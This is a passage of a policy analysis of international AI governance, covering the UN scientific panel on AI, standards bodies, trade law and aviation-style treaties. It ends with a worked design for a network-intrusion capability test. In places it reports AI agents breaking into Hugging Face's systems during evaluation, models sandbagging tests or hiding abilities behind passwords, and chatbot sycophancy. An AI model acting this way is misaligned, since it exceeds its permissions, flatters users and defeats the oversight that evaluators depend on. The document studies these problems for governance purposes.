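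The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the incident involved a combination of conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that these systems would remain controllable.

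The brief separates what has happened from what might happen, which makes it easier to use than the corresponding passages in the July report. But Oweke points out that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week.

### The evidence dilemma

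The January 2025 safety report named the difficulty behind all these findings the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on weak evidence, they may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or become impossible to prevent. The UN panel adopted the term in July.

Every new technology poses some version of this problem, but it is worse for AI because research takes longer than development. A careful trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory work needs ethical approval, volunteers and months of work. By the time the results appear, the developer may have replaced the model, and few people may still use the version that was studied. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, according to the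 UN panel, so the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

Government experts also lack access to some of the evidence. The panel notes that developers design most of the safety tests and largely choose which results those experts see. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, even a complete set of results might mislead. Time alone would not fix either problem, so a government that waits for certainty might never get it.

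The dilemma is weak as an argument because it can seem to justify any restriction. If a lack of evidence is never a reason to wait, a worried government can always claim that proof would come too late. A rule made under uncertainty therefore needs to specify which findings would tighten or relax it. The Montreal Protocol came close to this with its scheduled assessments.

For AI, the 2025 safety report described two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can agree in advance on protective measures that take effect when a particular warning sign appears, rather than negotiating them in an emergency. Alternatively, developers can be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both approaches still need an agreed test. The UN panel adds a third source of information, gathered by watching how systems behave after release and collecting reports of incidents.

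More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) observes that the case for such limits rested mostly on extrapolation at the time, but partly on incident reports a year later. The Hugging Face incident gave assessors better evidence than a laboratory experiment, but only because safeguards had already failed, and a single case cannot establish how often such failures will occur.

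### Industry ties and missing rules

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke. The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Nearly all the governments that negotiated the resolution wanted to keep the panel independent of these firms, though they disagreed about much else. Oweke adds that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

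The argument for including company scientists is that they know things nobody else does. The panel itself complains that outsiders cannot see inside proprietary systems, and a panel with no industry experience would find it harder to spot what a company had left out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a way to get this knowledge without giving companies control. The main expert committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government. Companies would sit on a separate advisory council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry links. The General Assembly chose a looser arrangement.

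Disclosure could make up for some of this. A July 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) would have required every candidate to declare financial, professional and personal interests. A year later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report contained no declarations by individual members. The panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. Tucker and colleagues said this was not proof of capture, and pointed to better models such as the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

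In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A connection to a company's funder is weaker than a salary from the company, but full declarations would have let readers judge for themselves and left the panel less exposed to the accusation.

The panel does not appear to protect the industry in its publications. In July it wrote that assurance of safety depended largely on developers' goodwill and called for independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo. In September it devoted its first brief to an embarrassing failure at OpenAI. However, its sources could still introduce bias. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own products, yet uses benchmark scores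 and forecasts from developers and groups close to them without explaining how it corrects for this.

The panel's lack of written procedures makes all these complaints harder to answer. The IPCC's member governments decide how its authors handle conflicts of interest, drafts and disagreements. Governments could not agree on such rules for the panel, so Resolution 79/325 left them out, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to devise the rules they then apply. Before the panel first met, the British delegate urged its members to agree on and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion. The July report does not include this information.

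It explains that members have the status of UN "experts on mission", and that each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This is a safeguard against governments giving members orders, but it does not show how the 40 members agreed on a paragraph about loss of control, or what happened if anyone objected.

According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat alone, preferring to draw on several UN agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with some staff from other agencies. To protect the science, the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. Tucker and colleagues want the scientific work separated more firmly from the office, because the office has its own policy aims. They would also replace national donations with a common fund,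 so that no government's support could be linked to a particular report.

### Who is responsible for what AI does?

A different criticism concerns the language of the July report. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions of AI since 2019 and finds that they gradually drop references to the people who build it. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and dropped the word "designed". The EU's AI Act restored "designed" but not the reference to human objectives. The UN panel's definition includes neither, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act".

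Salvaggio thinks this matters because countries without their own AI researchers may adopt the panel's wording in their laws. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed" sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened this tendency through their training methods and released the products anyway, which suited a business model based on keeping users engaged. Salvaggio also argues that warnings about powerful, independent machines are free advertising for the industry. If so, a panel that issues such warnings could serve the companies' interests, even if it appears to frighten their customers.

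The panel did write elsewhere in the report that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, a sentence that Salvaggio quotes with approval. Some of the disputed language is also useful, because developers often fail to predict what their systems will do and assessors need words for behaviour that nobody intended. Such behaviour need not excuse anyone, since the law can hold an owner responsible for a dog that bites. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would put its duties on developers and states however the panel defined AI. Even so, the panel could add developers to its definition in half a sentence without losing anything.

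The September brief revived the argument. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and of neglecting ordinary liability law. The panel had already described the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release, but said the graver concern was that current training methods might lead agents to adopt their own goals.

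Both explanations may be correct, but they lead to different rules. If poor security was the whole problem, an agreement could rely on audits of how companies manage risk, backed by liability for carelessness. If training itself produces agents that work around their instructions, even a well-run company could build a dangerous agent, and governments would need tests of the model and the power to halt its development. One incident isn't enough to settle how much weight each explanation deserves, and the panel would have helped governments more by setting out what evidence could settle it.

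### The American objection

At the vote in February 2026, the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel cannot regulate anything, and its reports are not allowed to recommend policy, so this description of it is mistaken. The objection is better read as a fear that a shared assessment tends to create pressure for shared rules, which the United States does not want. That fear is reasonable enough, since many of the panel's supporters hope for such rules. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay's delegate recalled the bloc's support for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries. The panel cites a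 UN agency's count that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Most of these countries have no way to examine a frontier model themselves, so their alternative to a UN assessment is usually one from a foreign government or a company.

American opposition is still a serious handicap. The panel estimates that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States. Two Americans sit on the panel, so it has American expertise, but the US government is not committed to its findings.

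Other governments also want to influence the panel. China urged it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". Members' ties to governments, as well as to companies, have raised suspicion. Ukraine abstained in the vote because of the Russian nominee, who it said had links to Russian institutions and a management role at a large state-owned bank.

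### One report or several?

Two bodies covered the same subject in the same year under the same scientist, so an obvious complaint is duplication. The UN panel answers that other assessments are limited by region or sector, or lack continuity, while it has a standing mandate from the whole General Assembly. In July 2026, as the panel's report came out, Common Dreams noted that the UN and its telecommunications agency were also setting up an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and its members include the head of Amazon. The commission is not a scientific body, but it makes the panel's answer less convincing, because a government might wonder which UN body to listen to on AI.

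Pouget, Dennis and their colleagues argued in 2024 that several assessments would be better than one. They doubted that any single institution could be broadly representative, scientifically strong enough and quick. A UN process could include every region and cover benefits as well as risks, which would win it acceptance among governments that care more about development than about frontier models. A smaller group of scientists, continuing the work begun at Bletchley, could concentrate on the most advanced systems and publish more often. If a political dispute stalled one process, as has happened at the IPCC, the other could continue.

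The division of labour has worked roughly as they hoped. The safety report covers frontier models in more depth, and the UN panel covers topics that the report mostly leaves out, such as crop forecasting and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel still gave too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, at the expense of the harms and inequalities that AI already causes, and that it didn't explain how it had ranked these concerns.

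Several reports would ideally also provide independent confirmation, since a government that distrusts one group of scientists might be persuaded if another group, chosen differently, reached the same view. The present arrangement provides less of this than it appears to. Bengio leads both the UN panel and the safety report, and the panel cites the 2026 report as its source for the evidence dilemma, the reliance on developers' goodwill and the main risks of misaligned AI. Citing a good review is normal scholarship, but a sceptic may fairly count the two bodies' agreement on these points as one opinion. Their agreement would be more convincing if one of them had a different chair, or if critics of each body formally reviewed the other's work.

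### Have governments acted on the findings?

The panel presented its July report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue does not negotiate rules. Part of it takes place in smaller groups, each led jointly by a government and another participant, such as a company or campaign group. Under the plan in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, panel members could open these group discussions with a short summary of the science.

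On the second day, the debate centred on who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the panel, told delegates that across 11 countries in the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit images of them (Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*). Findings like this can matter to governments that see loss of control over frontier models as a remote risk, and may make them more willing to take the rest of the panel's work seriously.

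There is less evidence that either body has changed what governments do. Even the most obvious example, the 21-country statement of 22 September 2026, was more likely influenced by the Hugging Face incident itself than by the panel's brief on it. The brief appeared only one day before the statement, and governments rarely agree on a joint text that quickly. Germany and Spain, which signed the statement, were also funding the panel's work before it had published anything, which suggests that they were already concerned.

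The safety report's influence is easiest to trace in California. A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom drew on the January 2025 edition in its recommendations on frontier AI, published that June. State legislators then used the group's work in a law, signed in September 2025, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Even there the influence was indirect, and the state had been debating such a law before the safety report's first full edition appeared.

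## How does a voluntary technical standard become a binding rule?

A scientific assessment can persuade governments that a danger is real, but someone still has to specify what developers must do about it. Standards organisations do much of this work, but companies are free to ignore their standards, just as governments are free to ignore the UN panel's reports. Law can give standards more force in several ways. A statute can give a legal advantage to companies that follow a standard, trade law can oblige countries to base their regulations on it, or a treaty can authorise a technical body to write standards that the parties must either apply or openly decline.

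### Who writes international standards, and how they vote

The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes ISO as a non-governmental organisation of 170 national standards bodies and the IEC as a not-for-profit with members from almost as many countries. Neither is an intergovernmental organisation, but the International Telecommunication Union, which also writes standards, is a UN agency with 194 member states.

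Each country has one member and one vote in ISO. China's member is a government agency, but the US member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit, so a country's vote does not necessarily commit its government. The members nominate experts to draft the standards. Many of these experts work for companies, which can afford to pay for their time.

Under the joint rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a standard normally goes through four steps.

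1. A national member or another authorised body proposes the standard. The committee's participating members, the countries that have signed up to do the work, usually have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five countries must nominate experts.
2. A working group writes a draft, and the committee sends it to national members for at least eight weeks of comments. The committee must respond to every comment.
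3. When the committee's chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, all national members vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
4. If that vote leads to technical changes, the members usually vote once more, over six weeks, on a final text that they can no longer amend.

An ISO draft passes either of its last two votes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. Consensus means that no important interest remains opposed on a substantial issue, but the chair decides whether an objection meets that description, and under the rules sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A determined government can hold up a sentence in an IPCC summary, but other members can outvote that government in ISO.

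In September 2007, the draft standard for Microsoft's Office Open XML document format missed both approval thresholds, with only 53% of participating members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against. After a meeting to address the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. The draft then passed, with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against, as Quality Digest reported. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully. Critics accused Microsoft of encouraging its business partners to join the national committees that decided how countries would vote. A frontier developer would have at least as strong a motive to do this if a standard could halt its next model.

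The voting and comment periods for an ISO or IEC standard take 38 weeks at their default lengths, and drafting takes much longer. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. The time laboratories spend trying out a test method to see whether their results match does not count toward this limit. A standard for AI evaluations would need such trials, so it could take longer.

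A committee that needs to publish quickly can issue a Technical Specification, which is meant for subjects still under development. It requires only one eight-week ballot and approval by two-thirds of the participating members that vote. But ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, which would be awkward for a treaty that requires every institute to run the same test.

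### When a law refers to a standard

Since the 1980s, the EU has passed laws that set general requirements and left standards organisations to fill in the technical detail. The AI Act, for example, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to be appropriately accurate and secure, but an engineer also needs to know how to measure accuracy and security and what results are good enough.

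The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee drafts it, and the national members vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks that the text accurately reflects the law. It also publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The document is now a "harmonised standard", and a system that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

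A company may choose another method, but it then has to prove that its method satisfies the law. For some biometric systems, a provider can assess its own product only if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must pay an independent body to do it. In 2016, in a dispute over defective building stone in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. It relied on that ruling in 2024 when it held that the public should have free access to harmonised standards on toy safety.

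This arrangement makes the law depend on the standards being ready, and the AI standards were not ready in time. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and who could take part. Smith believes these disputes reflected a real conflict between finishing on time and producing sound standards with broad support.

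In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures intended to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. These included asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A small group can agree on a text sooner, but it also excludes more of the committee's members from the drafting.

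By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was in place. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging still to come, though it also claims that "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 covers how a provider organises, controls and documents its work, and a provider can do all of that well and still build a system that performs badly.

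EU legislators responded to the delay by postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation gives late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Companies that follow EN 18286 are therefore currently presumed to meet a duty that does not yet apply to them.

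This is worrying even if nobody stalled on purpose. Companies that send experts to a standards committee may also gain when a rule starts late, and here the committee's delay gave them at least an extra year. If a rule in an AI agreement could not start until an outside body finished a test, developers would have the same opportunity on a more dangerous subject.

As a fallback, the AI Act already lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself in some cases where the standards organisations fail to deliver. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using these specifications and firmer deadlines. The plan aims to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026)), which is still a long time to wait for a test of a frontier model.

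Another problem is that the work is closed. A complainant questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of experts on it, according to correspondence published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Ombudsman's decision, recorded alongside the European Commission's reply (2026), found no maladministration. But the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked for more openness, as reported in her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If a standard has the force of law in practice, people affected by it have a good claim to know who wrote it and what they argued about.

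### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers the models most relevant to an AI safety agreement. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for those that pose "systemic risk". As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models and had directed companies to a code of practice instead.

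Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show how they meet their duties under the Act, while those that don't have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Much of the code concerns how a company manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one such commitment. Providers must decide who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. They must also describe this division in their published or internal safety frameworks, give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote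 a healthy attitude to risk. An auditor could check much of this from documents and interviews. But the report was published to interpret the commitment more than a year after the code came out, which suggests that companies could reasonably disagree about what it requires.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity, so a signatory that follows it may still have to persuade the regulator that it has met the law. The original AI Act allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

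Even so, the code is more than a promise, because the duties behind it also apply to companies that refuse to sign. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that those duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Drafting a detailed text outside the standards system was also several times faster than drafting one within it. Governments elsewhere could copy the method, but they would need to rewrite the code before adopting it, because EU institutions commissioned it to explain EU law.

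### When trade law points to a standard

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, gives international standards legal weight to stop countries from using product rules as disguised protectionism. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves certain objectives, including safety and national security, and accords with the international standard, other countries must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

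The leading case concerned which tinned fish could be sold as sardines. A 1989 EU regulation reserved the name for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, allowed producers to sell such fish as sardines if the label added a country, region, species or common name, as in "Pacific sardines". The standard was voluntary, and the EU had not followed it.

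Peru brought a complaint in 2001 and won. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that the EU had not used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation, because the regulation contradicted the standard. The duty to use the standard applied even to regulations older than the WTO agreement, and it did not depend on whether Codex had adopted the standard by consensus. Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate, and the Appellate Body found that it had. The EU had argued that its consumers would be confused, but it had not shown that most of them associated the word "sardines" with the European species alone. In 2003 the EU changed its regulation so that Peruvian producers could use the name "sardines" together with the scientific name of their fish.

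An international standard for AI evaluations could gain force in the same way. If a country's own testing rules conflicted with it, exporters' governments could demand a justification. But the WTO agreement applies only when a country chooses to regulate. Peru could challenge a sardine rule that departed from an international standard, but no country can use Article 2.4 to complain that another has no rule on frontier models.

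The agreement covers goods, but developers mostly provide access to their models over the internet, which is probably a service. A rule for robots containing AI would therefore fit the agreement much better than a rule for chatbots. The WTO's separate agreement on services requires less. Under it, members must take account of international standards that the regulating country applies when judging whether certain domestic rules are acceptable.

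Safety regulators may also find an international standard too weak. The exception for ineffective standards partly protects them, and the agreement recognises that countries may choose their own level of protection. But regulators who go further than the standard still risk a dispute, so a lax AI standard could be worse than none. Whether a standard counts as international also depends on who wrote it. In a 2012 ruling on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a standard as international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. A test agreed by an invitation-only group of AI safety institutes would probably be rejected for the same reason.

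National security is the largest gap. WTO law allows a government to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another international emergency. In 2019 a panel decided that judges may check whether those circumstances exist, but the United States insists that each country decides for itself. When panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the United States appealed to the Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so the complaints remain unresolved. If governments treat frontier AI as a matter of security, as the US and China increasingly do, trade law will have less influence over the most important models than over any others.

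### When a treaty hands the job to a technical body

Civil aviation has the most developed system of the three. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. States accepted some general duties in the treaty itself and left ICAO to write detailed standards on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control.

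Expert panels draft these standards and the member states comment on them. ICAO's Council, an elected group of states, can then adopt them by a two-thirds vote. Each standard takes effect after at least three months, unless a majority of all member states object. National parliaments do not have to ratify it. The process usually takes about two years, which is quicker than for most ISO standards, even though the result is legally stronger.

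A government that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard, within 60 days if the standard is a change to an existing one. ICAO then tells the other members. This right to opt out makes it easier for governments to accept majority voting, since none of them has to follow a standard it finds impossible. A government that does nothing remains bound by the standard, so ordinary bureaucratic inertia favors the standard. In practice, some states have neither complied nor notified ICAO.

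Declining a standard can also restrict a country's airlines. Other states must recognise the airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences a country issues only if that country meets ICAO's minimum standards. If it falls short, its airlines may be unable to land at some foreign destinations.

For decades ICAO mostly took governments at their word about compliance. It began voluntary safety audits in the 1990s and made them compulsory for its members in 1999. The auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. The national authority remains responsible for inspecting each aircraft.

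The United States had already started its own checks on whether foreign aviation authorities enforce ICAO standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and concern about foreign airlines' safety led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create a review programme in 1992. If an authority fails the review, its country's airlines can generally keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also have to stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

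Mexico failed this review in May 2021 and did not regain its full rating until September 2023. Until then, Aeroméxico and other Mexican airlines could not add American routes, even if their safety records were good, while their American competitors could. This gave the airlines a reason to press their government to repair its oversight. ICAO set the standard, but a single powerful state enforced it by limiting access to a market that others wanted to enter.

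### Which route could carry an AI agreement?

| Route | Speed | Force | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law refers to a standard | Slow: often several years, though the EU's code of practice took less than one | Strong within one jurisdiction, where regulators can fine companies | Companies can use another method if they prove that it works; other countries are unaffected |
| Trade law points to a standard | Slow: the standard must exist first, and disputes take years | Moderate for goods, weak for services and security | Countries that do not regulate, and those that show the standard is unsuitable or invoke security |
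| A treaty delegates to a technical body | About two years per standard in aviation, after years spent negotiating the treaty | Binding on states by default, with audits and restrictions by other states | Any state that openly notifies a difference |

Of these, only a treaty with a technical body could bind every party to the central promise of an AI safety agreement, which is to halt any model that fails an agreed test. An EU law cannot oblige the American or Chinese government to do that, and the WTO has no power to make either of them regulate. In September 2026, 21 countries called for a body to set AI standards and verify compliance. Such a body would be similar to ICAO.

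However, an AI treaty would need to limit the right to opt out. When a country notifies ICAO that its pilot training differs from the standard, it mostly endangers people who fly on its airlines, and other countries can protect themselves by keeping those airlines away. Opting out of a test of whether an AI model helps users make biological weapons would endanger everyone, because a virus made with the model's help could spread even to countries that refused to buy the model. The Chicago Convention already allows no right to differ from ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no state is in charge. An AI treaty could do the same for its few most important tests and allow differences on other standards, such as how a developer documents its work.

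Aviation is a poorer model for military AI. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and governments might never have agreed to it if it did. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would include military models, so states would have to accept outside standards for their military systems, which the Chicago Convention did not require.

The United States and China both belong to ICAO and have accepted its majority voting for decades, so neither can object to such a body on principle alone. But they accepted it because their airlines needed to land in other countries, and AI developers can reach foreign customers without entering their countries. Until the two governments see a comparable benefit in common AI rules, domestic law is the more realistic place to begin. If the EU, California and a few other jurisdictions cited the same evaluation standard in their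 laws, developers would get used to one test and regulators would learn where it fails. Each government could still abandon the test at any time, but a later treaty body would have a standard already tried in practice that it could adopt.

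## Are there standards for the most dangerous AI risks?

ISO and IEC have published dozens of documents on AI, and China has detailed rules for testing chatbots, but most of this work concerns how organisations run themselves or the content models produce for the public. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends instead on an evaluation standard for determining when a model has become too good at attacking computer networks or helping people make biological weapons.

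### What ISO and IEC have published

By August 2024, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, according to Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Its 39 participating members included China and the United States. The committee's early documents defined terms, described ways to assess whether neural networks cope with unexpected inputs, and gave guidance on managing risk.

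Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Senior managers must adopt a policy and put named people in charge. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how they affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and how staff can report concerns, and an organisation may leave one out if it can justify doing so. An outside certifier can then check the management system and issue a certificate. Such certification is a form of conformity assessment, which uses testing, inspection or certification to show whether a product or organisation meets a standard.

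ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, so a hospital and a frontier developer can both use it. The auditor checks that the organisation has criteria and applies them, but does not judge whether they are strict enough. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. When it added stricter safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 that May, it relied on tests and a threshold that it had chosen itself, and the standard would have allowed it to choose others.

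Management standards are still worth having, because a good test achieves little in a company that ignores the result or lets thieves copy the model. But they have received most of the attention. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had begun with terminology, were moving on to management processes, and had much more to do on measurement and product testing. The only harmonised standard in force under the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, is also a management standard.

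The standards organisations' most prominent joint declaration does little to change this. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) issued the Seoul Statement, in which they promised to take the social setting of AI use into account when writing standards, to deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to involve a wider range of participants, and to work with governments and companies on training and expertise. The full text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), refers generally to "safe, and secure" AI but contains no commitment on dangerous capabilities, no list of standards to write and no deadlines. Attendance was also lower than ISO had announced, with about 270 participants from 49 countries instead of more than 300 from 65.

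### What Chinese standards test

Chinese standards are more specific. Fort describes early work by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security". Fort also mentions a draft standard with tests that a generative model must pass before its developer can register it. A national standards committee, TC260, published the final version in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

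The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and unreliable answers. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

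This is much closer in form to what a treaty needs than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because two testers can follow the same procedure and compare their results. The pass marks also suit the subject, since a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten does limited damage, but that failure rate would be far too high for requests to design a pathogen.

In its 2024 document, TC260 tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software or help make biological or chemical weapons. It provides no test for any of these. Chinese officials were willing to name the risks that worry AI safety researchers elsewhere, and they faced the same problem of how to measure them.

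### A capability standard, worked through

Computer attacks are a simpler example than biological weapons, because testers can run the same attack hundreds of times on copies of a simulated network without endangering anyone. A treaty might require states to halt any model that could break into a well-defended company's network without human help. A standard for applying this rule would have to specify the task, the testers' access to the model, how hard they must try to draw out its abilities, the pass mark and the number of runs.

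The task might be to copy a particular file from the innermost server of a network of 50 computers, all with current security updates, while monitoring software looks for intruders. These details matter because a model may succeed when nobody is watching but fail on the same network when a defender responds. The developer must not know the exact network in advance, or it could train the model to fail only on that network. The institutes would therefore need a stock of secret networks and a way to show that they are equally difficult.

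If testers had only an ordinary user's access, their results would reflect the model's safeguards as much as its abilities. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be capable of it, and the refusals will stop if someone finds a way around them or steals the model and retrains it. The standard would therefore have to require developers to give testers a version without these safeguards. Ideally, testers would also see the model's intermediate reasoning, which may contain signs that it has recognised that it is being tested. Developers will be reluctant to give a foreign institute this much access.

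Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It includes writing good prompts, supplying tools such as a web browser, letting the model make several attempts and choosing the best, and training it further on solved examples. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A test with little elicitation can therefore make a model look no more capable than its much weaker predecessor. The standard could set a minimum effort, for example four weeks' work by two experienced engineers and, for each run, a computing budget at least as large as a criminal group could afford.

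Some evidence suggests that a serious effort can also expose hidden abilities. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. A small amount of further training on good examples was often enough. But they warned that the method may be unreliable when testers have no good examples, which is likely once a model is better at hacking than the testers are.

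The pass mark depends on how often an attacker could try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failure has no consequences, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The standard also needs a rule for near misses. A model that reaches the innermost server every time but fails to copy the file has a success rate of zero, though it might succeed with a slightly better prompt.

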